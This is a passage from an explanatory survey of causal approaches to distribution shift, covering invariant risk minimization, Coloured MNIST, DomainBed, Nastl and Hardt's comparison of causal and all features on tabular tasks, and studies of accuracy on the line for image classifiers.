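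Simpler ways of using several domains don't achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the error in the worst training domain amounts to ERM with some domains counted more heavily than others. A model fitted to any mixture of the two hospitals' data would still give the blood test some weight. Using only features that have the same distribution in every domain would rule out exposure itself, which varies more at hospital B.

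### Coloured MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues altered MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random 25 per cent of the labels. Somebody who read every digit correctly would therefore match the label only 75 per cent of the time, in any domain. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80 per cent of pictures in one training domain, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test domain.

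Colour, like the blood test, is an effect of the label and predicts it better than the cause does. In training, a rule that uses only colour is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a rule that uses only shape. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so a learner cannot lower its training error by also using shape.

| Predictor | Accuracy in training domains (%) | Accuracy in test domain (%) |
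|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect use of shape (calculated) | 75 | 75 |

ERM's shift gap is 70 points and IRM's is 4. ERM's training accuracy is above 85 per cent, so the network had also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. The greyscale network does better than IRM, but its designers had to know beforehand that colour was irrelevant. IRM came within about six points of it using only the fact that colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training domain and 90 per cent in the other. Without that difference, colour would have looked like an invariant feature, and the penalty would not have discouraged its use.

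### How many domains are enough?

Real photographs have many features that vary with the setting. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed how this affects IRM in a simple model with unlimited data. Each case has a label, some invariant features that relate to the label in the same way in every domain, and some environmental features whose relation to the label varies. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and IRM searches for a linear representation, it finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features, apart from some special cases. With an equal number of domains or fewer, its best solution relies on environmental features.

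For example, suppose we score animal photographs for two background cues, greenness and fences, and both scores have variance 1 within each class. In one country, cows average 2 for greenness and 1 for fences. In another, they average 1 and 2. Camels average the negatives of these values in each country. Each cue's relation to the label changes between countries, but the sum of the two scores averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. A classifier that uses the sum is therefore equally good in both countries and satisfies IRM's constraint, although it will fail wherever camels graze on fenced pasture. Adding a third country would usually rule out this classifier, because the sum is unlikely to have the same relation to the label there.

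Coloured MNIST has one environmental feature and two training domains, so it has enough domains by this count, although the networks trained on it are not linear. Photographs might have hundreds of such features, and few data sets have hundreds of domains. With too few domains, IRM can even end up relying on environmental features alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such a predictor can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a condition for the linear case that required still more domains, but they were more optimistic about practice because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

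The nonlinear case is worse because adding domains one at a time no longer removes the bad solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training data and the ERM rule for all others. Nearly all the training examples fall in the first group, so the penalty used in practice is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a domain far enough from the training ones, the predictor almost always gives the same answer as ERM, and nearly all its answers can be wrong if the environmental features have reversed their relation to the label. Training domains that cover the whole range of possible conditions would prevent this, but ERM would then work too.

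This proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective would barely penalise it, but not that a network trained in the usual way would learn such a predictor. The networks trained on Coloured MNIST did not. Still, the guarantee that made IRM attractive is missing for the kind of model people use on images.

### The right constraint depends on the causal direction

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing what should stay invariant still requires some causal knowledge, even though IRM was supposed to make a causal graph unnecessary. The paper starts from a test that engineers use on language software, in which they change something irrelevant in a text and see whether the prediction changes. A program that estimates a film's star rating from a review should give the same answer if "Adam Sandler" becomes "Hugh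 Grant", since the actor mostly reveals the genre. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant to genre if no change of genre would alter its prediction.

Nobody can observe how a review would have read if the film had been of another genre, so training has to use a condition that we can check in ordinary data. The right condition depends on what causes what. In the film example, the reviewer's opinion influences the text, so the label causes the features. An invariant predictor's predictions must therefore not depend on genre among reviews *with the same rating*.

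The causal direction is reversed when a shop predicts from a review's text how many customers will mark it as helpful, because the text influences the votes. The shop might want predictions that ignore the review's tone, meaning whether it is positive or negative. If tone and votes are related partly through a common cause, such as the type of product, predictions must be independent of tone overall, without first grouping the reviews by votes. If the association arises instead from how the reviews were selected, and is purely spurious, the condition can again be that predictions are independent of tone among reviews with the same number of votes.

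Enforcing the wrong condition can make a predictor much less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 romantic comedies and 40 of 100 horror films get good reviews. A perfect predictor predicts good reviews for exactly those films. Its predictions depend on genre overall, but not among films whose actual reviews were equally good or bad. If its developers force it to predict good reviews equally often for both genres, it must get at least 40 of the 200 films wrong.

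A predictor can satisfy even the right condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition concerns groups of reviews and doesn't determine how each individual prediction would change. Requiring invariance can also exclude useful information. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review that helps other shoppers, but a predictor that has to ignore anything influenced by enthusiasm can't use the extra detail, even if it would help in every domain.

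It can be hard to decide whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. In Schölkopf's account of handwriting, the writer's intention causes the pixels. In a conversation Arjovsky and colleagues invented between two students, one points out that in most image data sets people look at a picture and then choose a label, so the pixels influence the label. If annotators nearly always agree, the relation from picture to label will hardly change between domains, and ERM has a good chance of working without training for invariance.

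### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several domains to predict well in a new one. They had tested these methods with different networks, data and tuning, so the results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who had developed IRM, built a common test called DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They ran nine algorithms on seven image collections, hiding each domain in turn and training on the others. They repeated the study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

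The collections were two versions of MNIST, Coloured MNIST and one with rotated digits, and five sets of more realistic pictures. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, while Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from cameras in different places. The algorithms included ERM and IRM, as well as a method that gives more weight to domains with larger errors and several that match the distribution of features across domains.

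ERM averaged 67.0 per cent on the hidden domains. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features, was the best of the eight specialised methods at 67.2, and IRM averaged 66.0. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the collections, including PACS, where it scored 85.7 per cent against 84.5. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which alters training pictures by randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring them.

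Augmentation is a way of imposing invariance. A network trained on images of the same cow in many random colours learns not to depend on colour, without any comparison between domains. The designer has to guess which properties are irrelevant, as with the greyscale digits. For that reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't use augmentation on the two MNIST collections, where everybody already knows which properties are irrelevant.

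Specialised methods might also have gained from more tuning, and the study doesn't show that they can never beat ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every collection except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not which label belongs to a picture. The other six collections therefore gave IRM little opportunity to show its strength. Whether such collections contain the shifts that matter in practice is disputed. Still, the result removed most of the evidence that specialised training was helping on realistic images.

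### Choosing a model without data from the new domain

Every method has settings that someone must choose in advance, such as the size of the network's training steps or, in IRM, the penalty weight λ. Researchers usually try several values and keep the model that scores best on held-out data, but in domain generalisation they have no held-out data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings, each time from 20 random combinations.

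| Data used to choose the model | ERM, all seven collections (%) | IRM, all seven collections (%) | ERM, Coloured MNIST (%) | IRM, Coloured MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Pictures from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST vanished when held-out pictures from the training domains were used to choose its settings. When the two training domains are those where colour matches the label 80 and 90 per cent of the time, the colour rule scores 85 per cent on held-out pictures and the shape rule scores 75, so choosing the settings with the highest score means choosing those at which the penalty has failed.

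Leaving out a training domain doesn't solve the problem. A colour rule learned in the 80 per cent domain scores 90 per cent in the other one and still beats a rule based on shape. Coloured MNIST also has only two training domains at a time, so leaving one out gives IRM no second domain for comparison.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using pictures from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2 per cent, almost 12 points above ERM. The penalty can therefore lead to a good model, but recognising that model requires information about the new domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this kind of selection as a valid test. On the other six collections, IRM's average was 1.8 points below ERM's even with test-domain selection. A hospital with labelled cases from its own patients could use them to choose λ, but it could also use them to retrain an ordinary model.

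The figures for Coloured MNIST are averages over three experiments, one for each hidden domain, which is why ERM scores 52 per cent here and 17 per cent in the original test. When the training data include the reversed domain, colour is almost useless as a predictor, so ERM should learn shape and score up to 75 per cent. This happens in two of the experiments. In the third, ERM should follow colour and score about 10 per cent. The average is then 53 per cent, a mediocre score that does not reveal the complete failure in one domain.

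### Later methods and tests

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, concentrated on that worst domain. They point out that a representation can pass an invariance test in training while containing only some of the target's causes, then fail when a missing cause changes. Their method learns two representations that together must hold all the useful information. Only one must be invariant, and the two must be statistically independent within each class. If the assumed graph is right, the invariant representation contains all the causes and nothing else. They report better accuracy than other methods in the worst domain, though not on average.

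Some newer methods beat ERM, but beating it by a wide margin remains hard. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to DomainBed on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging speakers' sentiment, and chose every model using only the training domains. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none wins consistently.

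Their results favour the newer methods somewhat more than that conclusion suggests. When the networks trained on several domains, a method called MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons, by between 1 and 8 points. The largest gain was on motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2 per cent and ERM 69.9. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as reconstructing one signal from another, but does not look for causes, so its success is not evidence for causal training. IRM was not in the comparison. Another method, MBCD, had the highest accuracy in two of the four comparisons on kitchen videos but the lowest on motor faults. On those faults, every method was far less accurate than a network trained on data from the test domain, which diagnosed 99.9 per cent correctly.

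Research on the causal side has moved towards causal representation learning, which tries to recover the underlying variables that cause one another from raw data such as pixels. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) address a problem identified by Veitch and colleagues, that the right constraint depends on an unknown causal structure. They consider three possible structures. In the first, the label causes the features, and the features must have the same distribution in every domain among cases with the same label. In the other two, features cause the label and there are hidden common causes. The second structure requires the label to have the same distribution in every domain once the features are known, much as in IRM, and the third requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain.

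Their method, SaCRL, trains with all three constraints together and measures how badly the representation violates each. It gradually shifts weight to the constraint with the smallest violation, because a representation should be able to satisfy the right constraint and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means losing useful information. This works only if the training domains differ in enough ways to tell the structures apart. The list of three is also complete only if the domain acts through hidden common causes and does not directly alter the relation between features and label. Lucas's change of policy would break that second condition.

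Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL beats methods with a fixed constraint on Coloured MNIST and achieves the best accuracy so far on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, three of DomainBed's realistic image collections. If other researchers can reproduce this under DomainBed's rules, it would be the clearest evidence yet that causal training helps on realistic images. But earlier methods also reported record scores on these collections, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then beat with ERM. Neither DomainBed nor the 2026 comparison shows a causal method that reliably beats ERM without data from the new domain.

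## Causal features against all features on sixteen prediction tasks

IRM has to find causes in raw inputs such as pixels, so when it fails, the reason may be that it didn't find them. Tables of data allow a more direct test because each column has a name, such as age or blood pressure, and people who know the subject can judge which columns influence the target. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Nastl and Hardt trained some models only on the columns judged to be causes and others on every column, then compared the two in new domains.

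They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023 to measure how well models for tabular data cope with distribution shift. Each task splits its cases into domains by a characteristic such as region, race or type of insurance. Six of the tasks show the range:

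| Target | Training domain | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White Americans | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High income | Rest of the US | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Normal weight or underweight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Unemployment | High-school graduates | People without a diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
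| Correct answer in an online exercise | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Patients not on Medicare | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue. Their wider "arguably causal" set adds features that the target may influence in return, and features that plausibly but not certainly influence the target. They called a feature anti-causal only if the target almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue.

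In the diabetes task, the four causal features are education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking are also only arguably causal, since a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. The six anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to buy. The four causal features therefore leave out some of the best-known risk factors for diabetes.

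The models included ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand distribution shift. Nastl and Hardt ran all 23 methods on the eight tasks that had enough data from several training domains, but could run only 12 on the other eight. With 50 settings for each method and three sets of features, this came to 42,000 models. For each method, they kept the settings that scored best on held-out data from the training domain, as in DomainBed's main comparison.

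### What the models did in new domains

In all 16 tasks, using every feature gave the highest accuracy, within the error bars, in both the training domain and the new one. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the strict causal set in all 16.

Using only the causal features generally didn't reduce the shift gap, which could have justified their lower accuracy. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more with the causal features than with all features. It fell less in only one, hospital mortality, where the model using causal features simply predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The arguably causal features did better, with a shift gap indistinguishable from that of all features in 15 tasks.

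Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal. Used alone, these features did no better in the training domain than giving everyone the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This can happen because a feature affects accuracy only when it changes someone's predicted answer. If high blood pressure raises the chance of diabetes from 10 to 25 per cent, the best guess is still "no". For an obese older person whose chance was already 40 per cent, it can change the best guess to "yes".

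Methods that search for causes automatically didn't help. In the eight tasks with several training domains, IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to recover causes from data mostly found none. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in one task out of six. The PC algorithm, which builds a graph from tests of statistical independence, did so in four out of 14, and a version that allows for hidden variables did so in one out of 14. In the diabetes task, PC and this version both identified high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect. In a trial run on 1,000 sampled records, another algorithm identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

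### How far the comparison can be trusted

In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features mostly just predicted the more common outcome. We can learn little about whether causal relations carry over to new domains by comparing other models with these, because these have hardly learned any relation. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people who have the outcome and people who don't, so that always answering "no" scores only 50 per cent. Their conclusions held. But changing the metric doesn't add information that is missing from the strict set of causal features. For hospital mortality, that set contains only five of the 7,491 features, and none of the five records how ill the patient is during the stay.

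The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison, and it gives a weaker case against causal selection. Removing the other features didn't narrow the shift gap, but it usually didn't measurably widen it either.

Errors in deciding which features are causal are unlikely to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt trained about 460,000 more models to check this. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, no random subset significantly beat the full set. A better subset may still exist, because 500 is a small sample. The 23 features in the income task allow over eight million subsets, and nobody has shown how to find a better one without data from the new domain.

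The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the target is whether a student gets a question right at the first attempt. Models did better at new schools without the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, but Nastl and Hardt leave the exact reason open. Perhaps a skill is harder or easier depending on what a school has already taught, so success rates learned at 700 schools don't hold at the others. The exception doesn't support selecting only causal features, because the skill feature is one of the clearest causes in the study.

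Nastl and Hardt argue that their findings don't contradict the theory, because data like these rarely meet the assumptions of the worst-case theorem, such as having every direct cause among the inputs. In their simulations, causal features did better only when a strong shift affected the anti-causal features and nothing else. It is hard to tell whether the 16 real shifts were mild. Nastl and Hardt measured how much the relation between inputs and target changed, but their values range from 0.01 for childhood lead exposure to 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care, which is too wide a range for comparing tasks.

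### When using every feature is the right choice

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all features might work. Domains are positive reweightings of each other if every kind of person in one also appears in the others, though in different proportions. In that case, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain has the fewest errors in all of them.

An invented example shows when this is true. In the training domain, 40 per cent of people have high blood pressure. Of these, 60 per cent have a certain disease, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The best rule predicts the disease for everyone with high blood pressure and no one else.

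| New domain | Ill, with high blood pressure (%) | Ill, without it (%) | Accuracy of the old rule (%) | Accuracy of the best rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 60 | 10 | 78 | 78 |
| High blood pressure twice as common | 60 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Half as many ill people, as many healthy ones | 43 | 5 | 78 | 82 |
| Relation weakens | 55 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Relation reverses | 10 | 60 | 28 | 72 |

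When high blood pressure becomes twice as common, the old rule loses 12 points of accuracy but is still the best available, so no causal analysis could improve on it. Halving the number of ill people is also a reweighting, but the weights now depend on the outcome. The chance of illness among people with high blood pressure drops below half, and the best rule is then to predict that nobody is ill. The argument therefore requires weights that depend only on the inputs, a restriction that Nastl and Hardt do not state. It can fail badly when the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, although the same rule remains best if every group stays on the same side of 50 per cent.

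The second row also shows the effect of leaving blood pressure out of the model. In the training domain, 30 per cent of people are ill, so without other information the best guess is that nobody is, which is right 70 per cent of the time. In the new domain, 50 per cent are ill, so the same guess is right half the time and accuracy falls by 20 points instead of 12. A relation that is stable given all the inputs can become unstable given only some of them, which may be why the strict causal set often had the larger shift gap.

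The argument concerns the best possible classifier, which a real model only approximates. Nastl and Hardt say that standard methods often come close to it when a table has relatively few columns. That is plausible for a table of 25 survey answers, but much less so for the intensive-care tasks, which have 7,491 features.

### When a cause is missing

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out what happens when the data lack one of the target's causes. In their example, the target is Y = C1 + C2 + noise, and C1 is unmeasured. The data do include X = C1 − C2 + noise, which doesn't influence Y but carries information about C1. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1.

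With unlimited training data from this model, the rule that uses only the known cause, C2, has a mean squared error of 2. Adding X lowers it to 1.5. Now suppose the average of C1 rises by 2 in a new domain, while the mechanism that produces Y stays the same. The causal rule's error triples to 6, but the error of the rule with X rises only to 2.5, because X reflects part of the change. The causal rule has the lower error only if X becomes unreliable, which here means that its noise variance more than triples.

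Searching for invariant features can't solve this problem, because when the average of C1 varies between domains, no set of the measured features has a stable relation to Y. For example, Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, treating each day as a domain. These measurements leave out obvious causes such as the hour. Invariant causal prediction found no causes, so it predicted the average, with an error of 47.4, compared with 35.1 for least squares on all four measurements.

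Zuo and Wang's method uses the inputs from a new domain, without the outcomes, to choose which features to use there. It reduced the error on the bicycle data to 33.8, but a model that adjusted all its weights to each day had a lower error of 30.4. On census incomes from different states, the method barely improved on least squares, from 0.6165 to 0.6140. Extra variation in C1 makes X more useful and extra noise in X makes it less useful, but both can change the inputs in exactly the same way. Zuo and Wang prove that in that case no method can tell them apart without outcomes or outside knowledge.

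Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that influence both the inputs and the target. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both a family's income and whether it receives food stamps. In their simulation, Y rose with X within every domain, but differences in the hidden variable made Y appear to fall with X when the data were pooled. Ordinary regression and IRM both learned the wrong direction. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden variable improved the predictions.

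They also reran part of Nastl and Hardt's comparison on eight of the tasks, averaging each method's results over five random, untuned settings.

| Method | Causal (%) | Arguably causal (%) | All features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Standard neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (weights the worst domains more) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
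| VREx (penalises unequal errors across domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

In the new domains, the strict causal set again had the lowest accuracy with every method, about 3 to 7 points below using all features. But the arguably causal set did slightly better than all features with three of the five methods. Causal selection therefore seems to lose accuracy mostly by dropping probable causes that experts can't be sure about, and much less by dropping features that clearly aren't causes.

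The evidence that hidden confounding explains the real results is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer confounding because the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them all differ across domains, but a direct change in the mechanism that produces the outcome could cause the same pattern. Their estimates of the change in the relation are also suspect. They use mutual information to measure how much the domain reveals about the outcome once the inputs are known. For seven tasks they report values of roughly 2, although mutual information about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 1 bit.

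### Are the causal features the stable ones?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. The relation changed most for some features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables had interfered, so Nastl and Hardt's study shows the assumptions of causal theory failing and doesn't really test causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt interpret their results similarly.

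They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. A developer with several training domains could check this. But the plots compare the training domain with the new one, and a developer who had that comparison could choose stable features directly, whether or not they were causes.

To show that causal features alone can predict better than all features, Machlanski and colleagues simulated a target equal to a causal feature plus a weighted sum of "non-causal" features and noise, then reversed the sign of the non-causal part in the new domain. With one feature of each kind, and all weights and variances equal to 1, the rule using both features has an error of 1 in training and 5 after the reversal. The rule using only the causal feature has an error of 2 in both domains. However, the "non-causal" features help determine the target in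 this equation, so they are causes too. The simulation therefore shows the value of features whose effect on the target stays the same, which is true of only some of its causes.

Many social scientists would expect causes to behave like this. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They also cite the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argues that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people assume. A school needs more teachers and rooms to make its classes smaller, so the effect may depend on how many good teachers are available. A defender of causal models can reply that the relation would be stable if the model included the supply of teachers and everything else that matters, which is right in principle, but hardly any data set contains all of those causes.

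### The search for counterexamples

Nastl and Hardt challenge supporters of causal methods to produce real data sets on which these methods succeed, and suggest two places to look. One is the pneumonia problem, where the model's users would change the treatment. The other is a study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models trained on the raw entries became much less accurate. Models remained surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped entries that measured the same bodily quantity. This is good evidence for using medical knowledge, but the experts only had to know which entries measured the same thing, not what causes death.

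More recent papers also report successes. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features from existing ones. On census data, the system kept between 91 and 95 per cent of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing method that built features from correlations did worse than a model using the raw columns. Because CAFE uses the graph to combine features, its result is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that discarding non-causal features doesn't help. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better predictions under shift. Its method looks for features that give a low average error and similar errors in every training domain, but a stable effect of the target can meet that standard as easily as a cause can.

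*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) comes closest to the original claim, because its model uses only variables selected by a causal search. The researchers trained it on patients aged up to 75 and tested it on older ones, and also trained it on admissions before 2014 and tested it on later ones. They report high accuracy on the older patients. They say that comparing their model directly with models that use non-causal variables may be unfair, because those variables may contain information theirs lacks, but a hospital choosing between the two kinds of model would need that comparison.

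## Image classifiers on new test sets: when accuracy carries over

Nastl and Hardt asked which columns of a table a model should use. Research on photographs offers much evidence on the more basic question of whether the classifier that does best on familiar pictures also does best on unfamiliar ones. If it usually does, developers can pursue accuracy without searching for causes.

Much of this evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, so their methods might have adapted to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set in the same way as the first. They took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about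 the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

| Classifier | Original ImageNet test (%) | Rebuilt test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1 | 24.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
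| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |

All the classifiers did worse on the new pictures, losing 10 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance can't explain losses this large, because a sample of 10,000 pictures measures accuracy to within about one point. Adaptation to the old pictures is also an unlikely explanation, because later classifiers had more opportunity to adapt but tended to lose less. On ImageNet, a classifier's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20 points, so each point gained on the old pictures came with slightly more than a point on the new ones.

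Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. So a small, unintended difference in how people selected the pictures lowered the best classifier's accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years, but hardly changed which classifiers were best.

### Accuracy on the line

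In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this regularity held for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in the training domain against its accuracy in a new one. They used the probit scale for both axes, which stretches the ends of the range so that 50, 84 and 98 per cent become roughly 0, 1 and 2. On many pairs of data sets, the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line. R² measures how much of the variation in new-domain accuracy the line accounts for, with 1 meaning all of it.

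| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife pictures (networks pre-trained on ImageNet) | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife pictures (trained from scratch) | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

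On CIFAR-10, more training data, longer training or a different network size moved a model along the line relating accuracy on the original and new test sets, but not off it. This relation is much tighter than existing theory guarantees, because the theory only bounds the difference between the two accuracies, and the bound is wide when the domains are very different.

Camelyon17 was an exception. It contains small pictures of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, which models classify by whether they show a tumour. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and these differences evidently affected some models more than others. The linear relationship also failed to hold when Miller and colleagues added a common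 kind of random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, and with a different split of the wildlife pictures.

Many researchers took the line as evidence that spurious correlations matter little in practice. If classifiers became more accurate mainly by relying on clues that fail elsewhere, the best ones in the training domain should be among the worst in the new one. Coloured MNIST behaves like this, with ERM ahead of IRM in the training domains and far behind it once the colours reverse. But on realistic pictures the lines sloped upwards, and ERM had also performed about as well as its competitors in DomainBed. The natural advice was to keep improving ordinary accuracy.

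That conclusion goes beyond what the plots show, because the line only compares models with one another. If all the classifiers rely on the background about equally, they can all lose accuracy in a new domain while their ranking stays the same. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line had an R² of 0.996, but accuracy still fell by more than ten points.

### The models that earlier studies left out

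Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed downward slopes because of the models they included. The researchers took ten networks already trained on the tumour pictures and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features.

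For nearly every network, there was a range in which accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The pattern disappeared when all ten networks were plotted on one graph using only the ordinary models after the tenth pass. Earlier studies had plotted their results in much the same way. Downward slopes also appeared on four of five further data sets, including one in which models sorted scientific abstracts by subject and the test papers came from a different period. In such cases, a developer who keeps the model with the best score in the training domain would miss the best model for the new domain.

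Errors in the training labels are one possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled examples, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of the picture, and that detail can mislead it in a new domain.

### Benchmarks that can't expose a shortcut

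In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues accept that accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in the new domain tend to rise together, but they argue that most benchmarks contain no shift that would make a spurious correlation harmful. They call such benchmarks misspecified because a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well in the new domain.

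Their analysis gives conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), describes the central condition. In the new domain, the non-causal correlations must either reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise.

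The blood-test example shows why a mild weakening isn't enough. At a hospital where the variance of the test's noise has doubled to 2, the distribution has shifted in the feature that should cause errors. But the rule that uses both exposure and the blood test still has a lower error than the rule that uses exposure alone, 0.75 against 1. A benchmark built from that hospital's data would rank the model with the non-causal feature higher.

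*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients in the training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A test at another hospital where most patients with the condition also have tubes would not reveal that the model relies on them. A well-specified test would need X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment, when a doctor would want help.

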